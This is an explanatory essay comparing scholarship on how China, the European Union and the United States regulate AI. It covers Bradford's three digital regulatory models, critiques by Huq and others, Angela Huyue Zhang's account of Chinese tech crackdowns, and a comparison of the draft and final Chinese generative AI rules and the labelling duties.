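# Comparative law scholarship on AI regulation in China, the European Union and the United States

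## Anu Bradford's three models of digital regulation and the case against them

Comparative law scholars study legal systems side by side. Those who work on artificial intelligence (AI) ask how China, the European Union and the United States regulate the technology, why their approaches differ, and whether the differences are shrinking.

The three jurisdictions organise AI regulation differently. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties according to the risk of a system's use and adds duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission supervises the general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. China's lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content as well as AI services. In 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures, which govern generative AI services for the public.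 The United States has no general federal statute on AI. Federal agencies apply older laws on matters such as consumer protection, the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and several states have passed their own AI laws.

Whether these systems are converging depends on whether one compares their rules (the legal duties), their aims (the purposes those duties serve) or their enforcement (how authorities apply them). They can converge in one respect without converging in the others. For example, two governments might both require a label on machine-made images, one to protect buyers from deception and the other to trace political satire to its maker, and perhaps only one of them would fine violators.

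### The market, the state and rights

Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) is the usual starting point for this debate. Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, calls China, the European Union and the United States "digital empires" because each has the means and the ambition to shape the digital order beyond its borders. At home, each follows a regulatory model, a typical set of aims and methods for regulating digital technology.

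Bradford calls the American model market-driven. It aims at free speech, an open internet and incentives to innovate, and it keeps the government's role small. One of her main examples is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The economic argument for this restraint is that intervention slows innovation, and the political argument is that it threatens individual liberty. The one standing exception Bradford allows is national security, where people expect the government to step in even in this tradition.

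China's model is state-driven. The government wants technological leadership, social stability and control over what citizens say to each other. Under the policy that outsiders call the Great Firewall, the authorities block and filter online content on a large scale, and Google, Meta and Twitter largely abandoned the Chinese market as a result. Chinese technology companies grew under lax regulation and in return carried out surveillance and censorship for the state. More recently, the government has used its antitrust law against the largest of them.

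The European model is rights-driven. Its best-known product is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which gives people enforceable rights over their personal data. Bradford also counts human dignity, fair markets and the protection of democratic institutions among the model's foundations. She writes that Americans tend to worry that governments do not understand technology, whereas Europeans tend to worry that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy.

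Bradford calls a conflict between the models "vertical" when a government confronts a firm, as in the long American dispute with the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and "horizontal" when governments confront each other, as with the rival export controls of China and the United States. A vertical conflict can become horizontal, as when European efforts to tax American technology companies led to negotiations between states over a new tax treaty.

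### How each power exports its model

The United States has spread its model mainly through private companies, whose products brought American assumptions about speech and data to the places where people used them. From the Clinton presidency to Obama's, the government also pressed other countries to leave the internet unregulated and uncensored.

China exports infrastructure through the Digital Silk Road, a programme under which its firms build telecommunications networks, data centres and surveillance systems abroad. In Bradford's example, Pakistan chose Huawei to supply its 5G network without competitive bidding after a Chinese state bank lent it $124.7 million and waived most of the interest. Chinese equipment works best with other Chinese equipment, so an early purchase tends to commit the buyer to Chinese technical standards for years.

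The EU exports its rules through what Bradford calls the Brussels Effect, a term she introduced in a 2012 article and made the title of a 2020 book. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because following one standard is cheaper than following several, as Meta did when it chose to extend GDPR protections to its 2.2 billion users. Foreign legislatures may also copy the rules. Nearly 150 countries now have privacy laws, and Bradford says most of them resemble the EU's.

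According to Bradford, the company route works only under five conditions, which Reichman and Purnhagen set out in *Taking Empires Seriously* (2025). The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to regulate, and the political will to write strict rules. The target of the rules must be unable to move elsewhere, as with consumer protection, since European consumers stay in Europe. Finally, the product must be hard to divide between markets, so that a separate European version costs more than it saves.

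Digital services often fail that last condition. Cohen, in *Who's Rulin' Who?* (2024), contrasts them with hardware. When the EU forced Apple to give up its proprietary connector, Apple switched to the standard one everywhere because a second production line made no sense. A platform, though, can show different settings to users in different countries at little cost. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges the largest platforms to open up to competitors, but Cohen found that companies subject to it were applying its interoperability and data portability requirements only for European users. She also disputes the American evidence that other jurisdictions copy EU law. Bradford treats California's privacy law as derived from the GDPR, but the Californian law leaves people to opt out of data sharing and gives them no enforceable right to limit data collection.

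Bradford suggested a different reason why one version of an AI model might serve the whole world. She argued that a developer who trained a model on European data would come under the AI Act and could escape it elsewhere only by retraining the model without that data. But the Act as adopted applies chiefly when a provider places a system or model on the European market or when people in the EU use a system's output. The origin of the training data does not determine whether the Act applies, so the pressure towards a single global model is weaker than she expected.

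### Two predictions

Bradford uses the typology to predict lasting conflict between China and the democracies, although trade ties should prevent a complete separation of their digital economies. She also expects the democracies to move towards the European model, because they find the American one too permissive and the Chinese one too oppressive. The main contest would then be between the European and Chinese models, and the United States would have to join the European side or accept growing Chinese influence.

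Her evidence for an American shift came from opinion polls, bills in Congress and antitrust suits against Google and Meta. In a 2020 survey, 72% of American adults said that social media companies had too much political power. She hedged the prediction, calling closer alignment with Europe "plausible" and noting that corporate lobbying, a deadlocked Congress and fear of losing ground to China might prevent it. She also wanted the shift to happen, which makes it harder to tell in places whether she is forecasting or recommending. The first of the book's main claims, as Review of Democracy (2024) summarises them, is that the American model *needs* to move towards the European one. By 2025 she regarded her hope of a transatlantic alliance as dashed, according to Wentker and Tuchtfeld's introduction to *Digital Empires – A Review Symposium* (2025).

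Applying the three models to AI stretches them somewhat. *Digital Empires* covers digital regulation in general, including content moderation, privacy, antitrust, taxation and telecommunications equipment. Bradford finished it before the EU adopted the AI Act, and when the book appeared in September 2023 she was still saying that the EU would probably pass the Act later that year.

### Huq's review

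The most developed criticism comes from Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago Law School. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), Huq looks at what governments do rather than what they say about their policies, and argues that the contrast between America and Europe is exaggerated.

Huq begins with American subsidies. Military spending helped create Silicon Valley, and federal tax credits and procurement helped Apple develop the iPhone. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing and created a 25% tax credit for investment. The US government also uses American firms and patents as instruments of foreign policy. In 2021 the Commerce Department pressed TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to hand over information about its customers. Huq doubts that a government truly committed to free markets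 would behave like this. He adds that many of Bradford's examples date from between the end of the Cold War and the 2008 financial crisis, which may have been an unusual period.

This evidence refutes the broader version of Bradford's claim, that the American government stays out of the digital economy. It does not refute the narrower version, that the government imposes few duties on technology companies, since a state can subsidize firms generously and still require little of them. Chip policy also falls largely within the national-security exception that Bradford had already made. Huq's point is stronger for the older civilian subsidies, which fall outside that exception.

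On Europe, Huq goes back to the founding treaties of 1951 and 1957, which created a common market but did not mention individual rights. The European Court of Justice began to review Community measures for violations of fundamental rights only in 1969. Monetary union later made the free movement of capital part of the EU's constitutional order. Bradford mentions that EU regulation has the "dual objective" of protecting rights and building a single market, but Huq thinks she passes over the market half too quickly. The AI Act supports his point, because its main legal basis is the treaty article on the internal market. He also notes her concession that European law long protected platforms from liability much as Section 230 does.

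Huq also objects that Bradford concentrates on the text of European statutes and says too little about their enforcement. Five years after the GDPR took effect, national authorities had not yet decided some 85% of complaints, according to a 2023 count by noyb, a privacy group. Noyb files such complaints itself and so has a stake in the matter, but Huq also cites other evidence of the GDPR's limits. A 2021 study found that the law cut the personal data that firms captured by only about a tenth and made the people who remained in the data easier to track. He expects similar trouble with the AI Act, which leaves many companies to judge the risk of their own systems. Bradford herself calls GDPR enforcement "lackluster", but she and Huq disagree about how much weight to give the problem. Their disagreement matters for the question of convergence, because if Europe often leaves its strict rules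 unenforced and America has few such rules, companies in the two places may face more similar conditions than the statutes suggest.

Huq's most useful argument is that Bradford uses "convergence" to mean both that other democracies copy particular EU laws and that they simply regulate more than they used to. Copying results from the size of the European market and the savings of a single standard, whereas a general turn to regulation results from public anger at technology companies, which gives legislatures no particular reason to choose the European design. Colorado's AI law of 2024, which sorts systems by risk much as the AI Act does, looks like copying. The African Union's Malabo Convention, which combines cybersecurity, electronic transactions and data protection in one treaty, looks like a region regulating on its own terms. Both would count as convergence in rules under a loose enough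 definition, but only Colorado's law would be evidence of European influence.

China's personal information law borrows terms from the GDPR but may not share its aims. Huq draws on the legal scholar Mark Jia, who argues that the Chinese law's central purpose is to strengthen the party-state's legitimacy by presenting the state as the protector of privacy. The law may still give Chinese users real protection. Huq concludes that a government does not have to choose only one of the three models, because a single statute can both serve the state and protect individuals.

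### Ideas or interests

These objections reflect a disagreement about causes. Bradford explains the models by each society's economic theories, political ideology and cultural identity, whereas Huq thinks that interests explain more than ideas do. He also sees a tension between her explanation, in which settled ideas determine how a country regulates, and her prediction that a few scandals will lead America to adopt Europe's way of thinking.

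Huq sketches an alternative to Bradford's typology, based on the elites in government and industry who control technology in each place. In the United States, technology companies depend on officials for subsidies, and officials depend on the companies for surveillance and leverage abroad. In China, influence runs only from the party to the firms. The EU has weak powers of enforcement and few large technology companies, so it can easily pass severe laws, because hardly anyone at home will fight them and foreigners bear much of the cost. Huq calls this a "regulatory simulacra state". His account can be tested, since it implies that European rules should soften as Europe acquires AI companies it wants to protect.

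Huq nonetheless accepts several parts of Bradford's account. He finds her state-driven model persuasive. Other governments, including the American one, have powerful surveillance tools, but in his view none of the other powers uses them on its whole population for political control as China does. The practice has deep institutional roots. Huq cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who found that the party-state was already watching about 3.5 in every 1,000 people before digital surveillance became widespread. Huq also agrees that conflict with China will continue, although he traces it to a rivalry between an established power and a rising one, in which digital regulation plays a small part. He grants that some EU rules spread, but doubts that Europe gains much power as a result.

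Bradford already answers many of these counterexamples in the book, where she presents each model as a central tendency with exceptions. She writes that markets do not always win in the United States and that the state does not control everything in China, but she claims that each government falls back on its own principles when it faces a hard choice. Huq replies that this makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since its defender can concede every awkward fact and still insist on the tendency.

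Huq is right about the danger, but Bradford's claim can be tested. She says the tendency should appear in decisions where the market, state control and individual rights conflict. American export controls on chips are a fair test, because they cost American companies sales. A European choice between privacy and the growth of local AI firms would be another. If governments repeatedly departed from their models in such cases, it would no longer be convincing to call the results exceptions. Huq's alternative needs to be tested in the same way, since one can usually find an interest behind a policy after the event.

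### What three boxes leave out

Other reviewers argue that three models are too few. *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*, Tuchtfeld's contribution to a symposium published by a Heidelberg journal in 2025, points to Brazil and India. In Brazil the courts have led the confrontation with technology companies, and a Supreme Court judge banned the platform X for refusing to remove content. India's government has built public digital systems for identification and payment, the "India Stack", which European projects such as the EuroStack now use as a point of reference, so in this case influence has run towards Europe. Cohen goes further and treats India as an emerging fourth empire. Wentker and Tuchtfeld report that Bradford has agreed that the Global South deserves closer study. Omitting these countries does limited harm to a comparison of China, the EU and the United States. It does more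 harm to the claim that other democracies are aligning with the EU, because testing that claim would require studying them.

The label "rights-driven" may also suit EU AI law less well than EU privacy law. Reichman and Purnhagen describe much of EU digital law as risk regulation. A right is a clear entitlement that a person can enforce once somebody has violated it, whereas risk regulation imposes precautions before anyone knows whether harm will follow. The AI Act relies heavily on such precautions. Protecting rights is among its purposes, but unlike the GDPR, it does not centre on a list of individual entitlements.

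The models also change over time. Wentker and Tuchtfeld observe that Bradford's view of geopolitics reflects the Biden presidency, when Washington and Brussels were unusually close. Tuchtfeld describes the alliance between the second Trump administration and the large technology companies as an odd variant of the state-driven model that relies less on legal coercion than on companies obeying in advance. If that is right, the United States stopped fitting the model Bradford assigned to it within two years of her book's publication.

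A typology is still useful under these conditions. It gives readers an idea of what to expect from each government, which helps them notice departures. Tuchtfeld's description of the US government is striking only to readers who have some sense of how that government usually behaves. A typology is much less useful for explaining the timing of policies and the choices officials make from year to year. In Bradford's own account, the Chinese government regulated its technology companies lightly for years and then fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion. Both policies count as state-driven, so explaining the change requires looking at who makes the rules inside the Chinese state and what those officials stand to gain or lose.

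## Angela Huyue Zhang's account of how China regulates

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, studies the officials who regulate Chinese technology companies and the people those officials deal with. Her book *High Wire* (2024) is about the government's campaign against those companies between late 2020 and early 2022. Zhang asks why a state that Bradford's state-driven model describes as firmly in charge left the companies alone for a decade and then acted against nearly all of them within months.

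Critics saw China's crackdown on technology companies as the Communist Party tightening its grip before its 2022 congress, while supporters saw it as an overdue attempt to curb monopolies and inequality. Zhang thinks both explanations have merit but are incomplete, because neither sufficiently accounts for what each participant knows and stands to lose.

### The dynamic pyramid

Zhang's dynamic pyramid model describes Chinese regulation as hierarchical in structure, volatile in process and fragile in outcome. The book's title compares the system to acrobats forming a human pyramid on a tightrope. Zhang (2022) had already worked out the main mechanism in *Agility Over Stability*.

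In Zhang's account, Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo are at the top of the regulatory hierarchy. Their legitimacy rests on economic growth, social stability and nationalism, which can require different policies. They are generalists, so they delegate most regulation to the agencies on the second level, which include central ministries and local governments. Agency officials watch for signals from their superiors, who decide their careers. Agencies also compete for jurisdiction.

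Companies occupy the third level. They rarely challenge an agency in court, but they lobby, share ownership with political elites and design products that fall between the mandates of different regulators. Consumers, small merchants and delivery workers are at the bottom. Their individual claims are usually too small to justify a formal complaint, and censorship makes it hard for them to complain together.

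Bad news is slow to reach the top of this structure because people at every level have reasons to withhold it. An official who reports that a favoured industry is harming the public is questioning the leadership's policy. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, made officials even more wary of taking the initiative. Companies also give the leaders a flattering picture of their business. The leaders may therefore not learn of a problem until it has become a crisis.

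The same incentives make agencies overreact. Once the leadership clearly wants action, an official is safer doing too much than too little. Each agency tries to prove its loyalty and enlarge its powers, and the courts seldom restrain any of them. Agencies that had done very little then all act harshly at the same time.

The results are fragile because investors know that companies cannot fight back and sell their shares at the first sign of trouble. The economic damage can far exceed what the regulators intended, and the leaders learn of it late. They eventually relax the rules, and new problems build up during the lenient period that follows.

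### Ant and Alibaba

The campaign began with Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Ant grew during the lenient period, when the leadership wanted internet companies to drive growth and antitrust officials hardly examined their mergers. It dropped "Financial" from its name and presented itself as a technology company, which helped it avoid the licences and other requirements for financial firms. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that the label also raised Ant's valuation to about $320 billion, roughly four times what a financial company would have fetched and more than JPMorgan was worth. She thinks financial regulators had good reason to fear the collapse of a company that size.

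In late October 2020, shortly before Ant was due to sell shares to the public, its founder Jack Ma attacked China's financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. According to Zhang, the regulators then had to report the problem to the top leadership. On 2 November, four financial regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to provide at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The authorities suspended the share sale the next day. About a week later the antitrust agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, published draft guidelines for online platforms.

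On 24 December the agency announced, in one sentence on its website, that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between Alibaba and its competitors. On the next trading day Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13%, wiping out over $100 billion. Four months later the agency fined Alibaba almost $2.8 billion, a record for Chinese antitrust enforcement but less than 3% of what the announcement had cost shareholders. Alibaba thanked the regulators, and its shares rose.

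Other agencies joined the crackdown. In July 2021, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. Zhang calls the legal basis dubious because the review procedure was meant for equipment purchases. By March 2022, China's technology giants had lost $2 trillion in value from their peak a year earlier, and the government began to signal that it would ease off. Zhang saw few benefits from the crackdown in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview from around the time of the book. No new competitors had appeared, investors had fled, and the crackdown seemed to have entrenched the dominant companies.

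The public events fit Zhang's model well. Her evidence is weakest on what the regulators told the leaders and when, because such conversations are secret and she has to infer them from the timing of events. The same events would also fit a simpler explanation, that Ma insulted powerful people and they retaliated. However, four agencies could hardly have written their lending rules from scratch in the few days after the speech, so the regulators were probably worried about Ant already, which supports Zhang's account. She also accepts that politics played some part, since the campaign soon spread far beyond Ma's businesses.

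### Strict rules and lenient treatment

Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that China's regulation of AI is in its lenient period. In her view, the rules offer "little protective value" to the public, although they look strict. The Interim Measures largely repeat duties from older laws without defining them, and they exempt systems that companies use internally or sell only to other businesses. Officials have applied the measures leniently. Eleven companies received approval to launch services within about two weeks of the measures taking effect in August 2023, and over 40 models and applications had approval by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to register with a local CAC office.

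Zhang explains the purpose of such rules with a theory from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams. He argues that a law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, because it helps people know what to expect and coordinate with each other.

The Interim Measures signaled to investors that the government supported AI. This was useful to know in 2023, because the crackdown was recent and the CAC's first draft had been demanding. The final version was much milder. Seven government bodies with different interests had issued it jointly, so investors could trust it more than a speech by any one official. Investors were used to looking for signs of government policy in laws. For example, a 2015 draft of China's foreign investment law would have restricted the offshore structures through which internet companies raise money abroad. The final law of 2019 didn't mention these structures, and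 many investors took this to mean they were allowed.

The measures also gave officials, judges and companies a shared goal. Zhang points to at least 17 city governments that offered AI start-ups vouchers for computing power. She also cites a Beijing court's decision in November 2023 to grant copyright in an AI-generated image. The presiding judge said afterwards that recognising such rights would encourage people to use AI. It is hard to tell how much of this the measures caused, because Shenzhen and Shanghai had passed laws to promote AI in 2022 and the central government had been subsidising the industry for years.

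Zhang expects this leniency to help Chinese firms in the short run. Their European competitors must prepare for the AI Act, which carries fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, and their American competitors face lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. The advantage shrinks when Chinese companies expand abroad and have to follow foreign rules. The leniency may also backfire at home, because large numbers of copyrighted AI-generated images could discourage the human artists whose work developers need to train their models.

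Zhang also thinks the leniency is letting risks build up. Security assessments concentrate on politically sensitive content, so they can miss fraud, industrial accidents and dangerous capabilities. Ethics reviews rely heavily on companies and research institutes to police themselves. She expects China's leaders to act decisively against a clear threat, because failing to do so would damage their legitimacy, but they may recognise it too late to reverse the harm.

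Zhang wrote less than a year after the measures took effect. A few months without penalties are weak evidence of how officials will apply a rule later, and her own model implies that enforcement can change very quickly.

### A prediction that can be checked

Zhang told Hendrix in June 2024 that Chinese AI regulation would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". In early 2025 she still considered it lax, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *China's Tech Tightrope*.

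If Zhang is right, officials should keep approving products and easing requirements while growth is the priority, but control political content strictly throughout. A visible disaster, or something else that alarms the leadership, should bring an abrupt change. Several agencies would act within weeks, some would stretch their powers, and the government would retreat once the damage to the industry became clear. Steady tightening without a crisis would count against the model, as would a serious accident followed by a narrow, measured response. China's AI rules of 2025 and 2026 provide a first test.

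Zhang's prediction has no deadline, and she does not say how bad the event must be, so a long quiet period cannot refute it. The best test would be an accident that everyone agrees is serious, because her model implies a particular kind of response to one.

Zhang's more recent work complicates the forecast. Since 2026 she and S. Alex Yang, a management scholar at London Business School, have compared the Chinese government to a platform company such as Apple, which sets standards and lets other firms compete. In Sinica's *The Platform State* (2026), they present this ecosystem of private firms as a solution to the information deficit of command-and-control government. That deficit also drives the swings in *High Wire*, so the swings ought to become milder. But competition mainly reveals which products are cheap and popular. Companies still have reasons to hide the harm their products do,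 so leaders may be as poorly informed about that harm as before. Zhang and Yang also distinguish physical AI, such as robots and self-driving cars, from generative AI, where they still see light regulation.

### Rules made step by step

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a less dramatic account. He worked backwards from the texts of the rules to the people who had proposed each part. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event creates a problem, and Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then debate solutions, and the bureaucracy writes the rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

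China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the party's fear of losing control over the news. Then journalists and academics documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous work, and the final rules included protections for those workers. Companies also influenced regulators, who adopted "deep synthesis", a neutral term for deepfakes that Tencent had popularised. Sheehan also shows that the CAC learned as it regulated. Its officials reportedly understood little of the technology when they first met AI companies, but they built a registry in which developers disclose how they train their algorithms, and reused it in later rules.

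Sheehan agrees that Xi personally cancelled Ant's share sale but finds no sign that Xi has managed AI rules the same way. State media have not described Xi as directing the rules, and they lack the uncompromising style of his interventions elsewhere.

In the courier example, regulators learned of a harm and responded with a specific remedy. This is evidence against the strongest version of Zhang's claim about late information. It also shows that some Chinese AI rules aim to protect the public, although she was criticizing the Interim Measures and local AI laws. Still, regulators acted slowly until the political mood changed. The party's worries about recommendation algorithms date from 2017, but the binding rules came at the end of 2021, in the middle of the crackdown.

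Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, describes the same gradual process in more detail. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who is not one of Angela Huyue Zhang's co-authors, calls the Chinese approach "small, fast and targeted". Regulators wait for a concrete problem, write a rule for that use of the technology, and build on it when the next problem appears. They started with recommendation algorithms, then regulated deepfakes, chatbots and, most recently, AI companions.

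Sheehan lists Zhang Linghan among the scholars who contributed to China's debates on AI governance, and the article appeared in the state-owned *China Daily*. The article is useful evidence of how people close to the regulatory process understand it, but it contains no data on whether the rules work. Zhang Linghan and Angela Huyue Zhang both say that Chinese regulators respond more to visible harm than to hypothetical danger. They differ over whether the harms will arrive in small enough increments for regulators to keep up.

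### From antitrust to AI

Reviewers of *High Wire* generally find the model illuminating but question how widely it applies. Yan (2025), in a review for a London law journal, objects that Zhang uses the word "regulation" loosely. Yan found that before the CAC existed, police could take control of an online company's output by unplugging its connection, which has little to do with regulation in the Western sense. Yan also finds Zhang too diplomatic about Xi's personal role and wishes she had made more use of the thousand or so court judgments she collected.

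Yeo (2025), reviewing *High Wire* for *Pacific Affairs*, asks whether generative AI will follow the same regulatory path as the platforms and what conditions would trigger a crackdown. Yeo doubts Zhang's claim that the CAC lacks capacity compared with older ministries, because the CAC has close ties to the party and is a politically powerful "supra-regulator". Yeo also does not expect American restraint to make Beijing cautious, since Xi has long treated cybersecurity as part of national security.

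The pattern could well carry over to AI, because AI officials answer to the same leaders as antitrust officials did and have the same motive to protect a favoured industry. Zhang also finds similar swings in China's handling of Covid-19 and the property market. But all of these cases ended in a crisis, and a fair test would include problems that officials corrected quietly. Zhang's own article describes one from 2023, when the CAC proposed loosening the rules on sending data abroad after businesses complained about them.

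AI also differs from the platform economy in ways that matter to Zhang's model. Platforms grew for about ten years with little supervision, whereas the CAC proposed rules for generative AI five months after ChatGPT appeared. The CAC's registry and security assessments regularly give it information that antitrust officials lacked, although mostly about content. The state invests in AI companies, buys from them and supplies them with data, and it needs them in its rivalry with the United States, so a crackdown on AI would harm its interests more than a crackdown on platforms would. These differences make regulators somewhat less likely to discover problems with political content late, but they do little to prevent late discovery of accidents in factories or laboratories. The state's stake in the industry may even make officials slower to report such accidents.

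### What one country's institutions can show

A study of China alone can show how differently a similar rule works there, but it cannot establish that countries are converging. Around 2020, China, the EU and the United States all acted against their largest platforms over similar complaints about market power. Technology companies in Europe routinely challenge the European Commission's decisions in court, and a US federal judge dismissed two antitrust cases against Facebook in June 2021. In China, by contrast, Alibaba accepted its fine with thanks. Zhang concludes that China is exceptional in how it regulates technology companies, but much less so in its reasons for doing so. On her evidence, some of the three governments' aims had become more similar, while their enforcement still differed widely.

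Zhang does not expect other countries to copy the Chinese method, because their courts would constrain it. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, Zhang (2025) counts judicial review and the independence of the states among the strengths of American AI regulation. But she told Hendrix that American policy towards Chinese technology resembles her pyramid. In matters of national security the president can act quickly with little judicial oversight, and policy on TikTok has swung back and forth as a result. If she is right, similar swings could appear in any country where the government gains concentrated power over AI that courts rarely check.

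## What the legal texts show when read side by side

Angela Huyue Zhang holds that the Interim Measures do little to protect the public. Her claim is partly about their wording, and readers can check that part against the text, though most scholars outside China have to use a translation. Stanford University's DigiChina project has translated and explained Chinese technology policy since 2017, including laws on cybersecurity, data and AI. Graham Webster edits it, and its contributors include Helen Toner of Georgetown University, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, the China analyst Paul Triolo and Matt Sheehan.

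DigiChina still publishes, but rarely. Its newsletter came out three times in April 2023 and twice in 2024. In June 2026, the newest item on its home page was a December 2025 study of publicly downloadable Chinese AI models. English readers often rely on another site, China Law Translate, for recent rules.

### Ten readings of one draft

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. An English version, *Translation* by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), appeared on DigiChina almost immediately. A week later, ten specialists discussed the draft in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*

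Several contributors thought the draft mostly extended older rules. Sheehan pointed out that it covered almost the same technology as the "deep synthesis" rules, which had been in force for only a few months. The CAC had written those rules with deepfakes in mind, then turned to text after ChatGPT appeared. Creemers recognised the lists of banned content and the liability of large providers from a decade of CAC regulation. Toner and another contributor, Caroline Meinhardt, found the rules on training data demanding. Kimball Chen, a student editor, thought the requirement that AI output be "true and accurate" could also burden companies, because language models learn patterns in text and cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, and the draft did not define accuracy.

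They disagreed about the consequences. Toner thought the strict, vague rules on training data would probably leave Chinese developers short of data, although they might also lead to better filtering tools. Creemers expected Chinese companies to build AI into products such as cars and household appliances, where political censorship matters less and government support is plentiful. Sheehan thought the CAC was becoming more capable with each regulation, but Triolo doubted that an agency used to filtering keywords could supervise systems that write a new answer for every user.

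Toner predicted the effects of the draft rules, and the CAC changed the parts that worried her before the rules took effect. China's later success with AI models therefore does not refute her prediction.

### From the draft to the final rules

Sheehan's first reaction to the final version, which Interconnected reproduced in July 2023, was that it was "*much* less strict". A comparison of the articles mostly confirms this. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text, available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, taking into account the type of service. Providers also no longer have to guarantee that training data are accurate, objective and diverse, but they must work to improve them. A single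 false sentence could have violated the draft rule on content, whereas a regulator enforcing the final rule has to argue that the company did not try hard enough.

The change in scope is harder to interpret. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and to services for the public. Toner was puzzled that this seemed to cover laboratory research, because the later articles addressed only providers. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng attribute the problem to translation. They say a widely circulated English version, worded almost the same as DigiChina's, is misleading because it makes serving the public a separate basis for coverage. The grammar of the Chinese sentence supports their reading that it was an additional condition, so the draft covered only those who developed or used such products *and*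 served the public with them.

The final measures expressly exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If DigiChina's translation of the draft was right, the CAC gave up a proposed power over research, but if Sun and Zeng are right, it only clarified a limit already in the draft. Someone comparing the two English texts would see a major concession that the Chinese texts may not contain.

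The draft also required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public, but the final rules require one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars had proposed this change during the consultation.

Deleted clauses can also mislead readers, because similar rules may remain elsewhere. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the final version dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a requirement that users register under their real names, and a sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their training data. But the final Article 7 still requires providers to use data from lawful sources. The Cybersecurity Law, which the real-name clause cited, stayed in force and requires real-name registration for many online services. Regulators can still impose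 fines under that law and the data protection laws.

The political restrictions hardly changed. Both the draft and the final rules ban content that promotes subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The CAC removed a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but it added one on harming the nation's image. It also made the final rules stricter in one important respect by adding a duty to report illegal content, and users who break the law, to the authorities. This fits Zhang's account, in which officials regulate a favoured industry lightly but keep firm control of political content.

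### A model law without legal force

In August 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law as a reference for legislators. The research organisation Concordia AI arranged an English version, which DigiChina hosted as *Translation* (2023) without checking its accuracy. Five commentators assessed the proposal in DigiChina's *Forum*.

The model law would create a "negative list" of AI activities that need a government permit, while developers of everything else would only have to register. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and Mingli Shi both thought the effect would depend on what went on the list, which the drafters had not settled. Shi also warned that the proposed National AI Office would need real powers, because several agencies already competed to supervise privacy and might do the same with AI. Qiheng Chen liked how the draft divided responsibility between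 the developers of a model and the companies that build products with it, but he wanted separate treatment for open-source models.

Zhou and Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, drew nearly opposite lessons about AI risk from the same draft, which contains material for both readings. Zhou cited its articles on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese experts increasingly shared international concerns about the most advanced systems. Costigan praised the draft for concentrating on present problems and avoiding the talk of apocalypse that she associated with American AI executives.

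Zhou and Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, also saw similarities to the AI Act, such as stricter treatment of riskier uses. These similarities are between the Act and a law that some scholars have proposed. Webster recalled that scholars at the same academy wrote a draft privacy law in 2005, and that little of it survived in the law China passed in 2021. Zhou, Cao and colleagues have since produced a third version of the AI proposal, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. China still had no comprehensive AI law in the autumn of 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

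### The duty to label AI-generated content

All three jurisdictions now have binding rules on labelling, although the American one comes from a state.

China's labelling measures, which appear in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AI services must add a visible or audible label to many kinds of content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a post is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI content they post, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. The measures contain no fines, so regulators must rely on penalties in other laws. Caixin Global (2025) found that DeepSeek, Douyin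 and other large companies had introduced labels or detection tools by the time the rules took effect.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to add machine-readable marks to the output. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this to their audience, so the duties bind both makers and users of AI (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Tools that only assist with editing are exempt if they do not substantially change the material. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide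 annual turnover, whichever is higher, and common technical standards for the marks are still unfinished.

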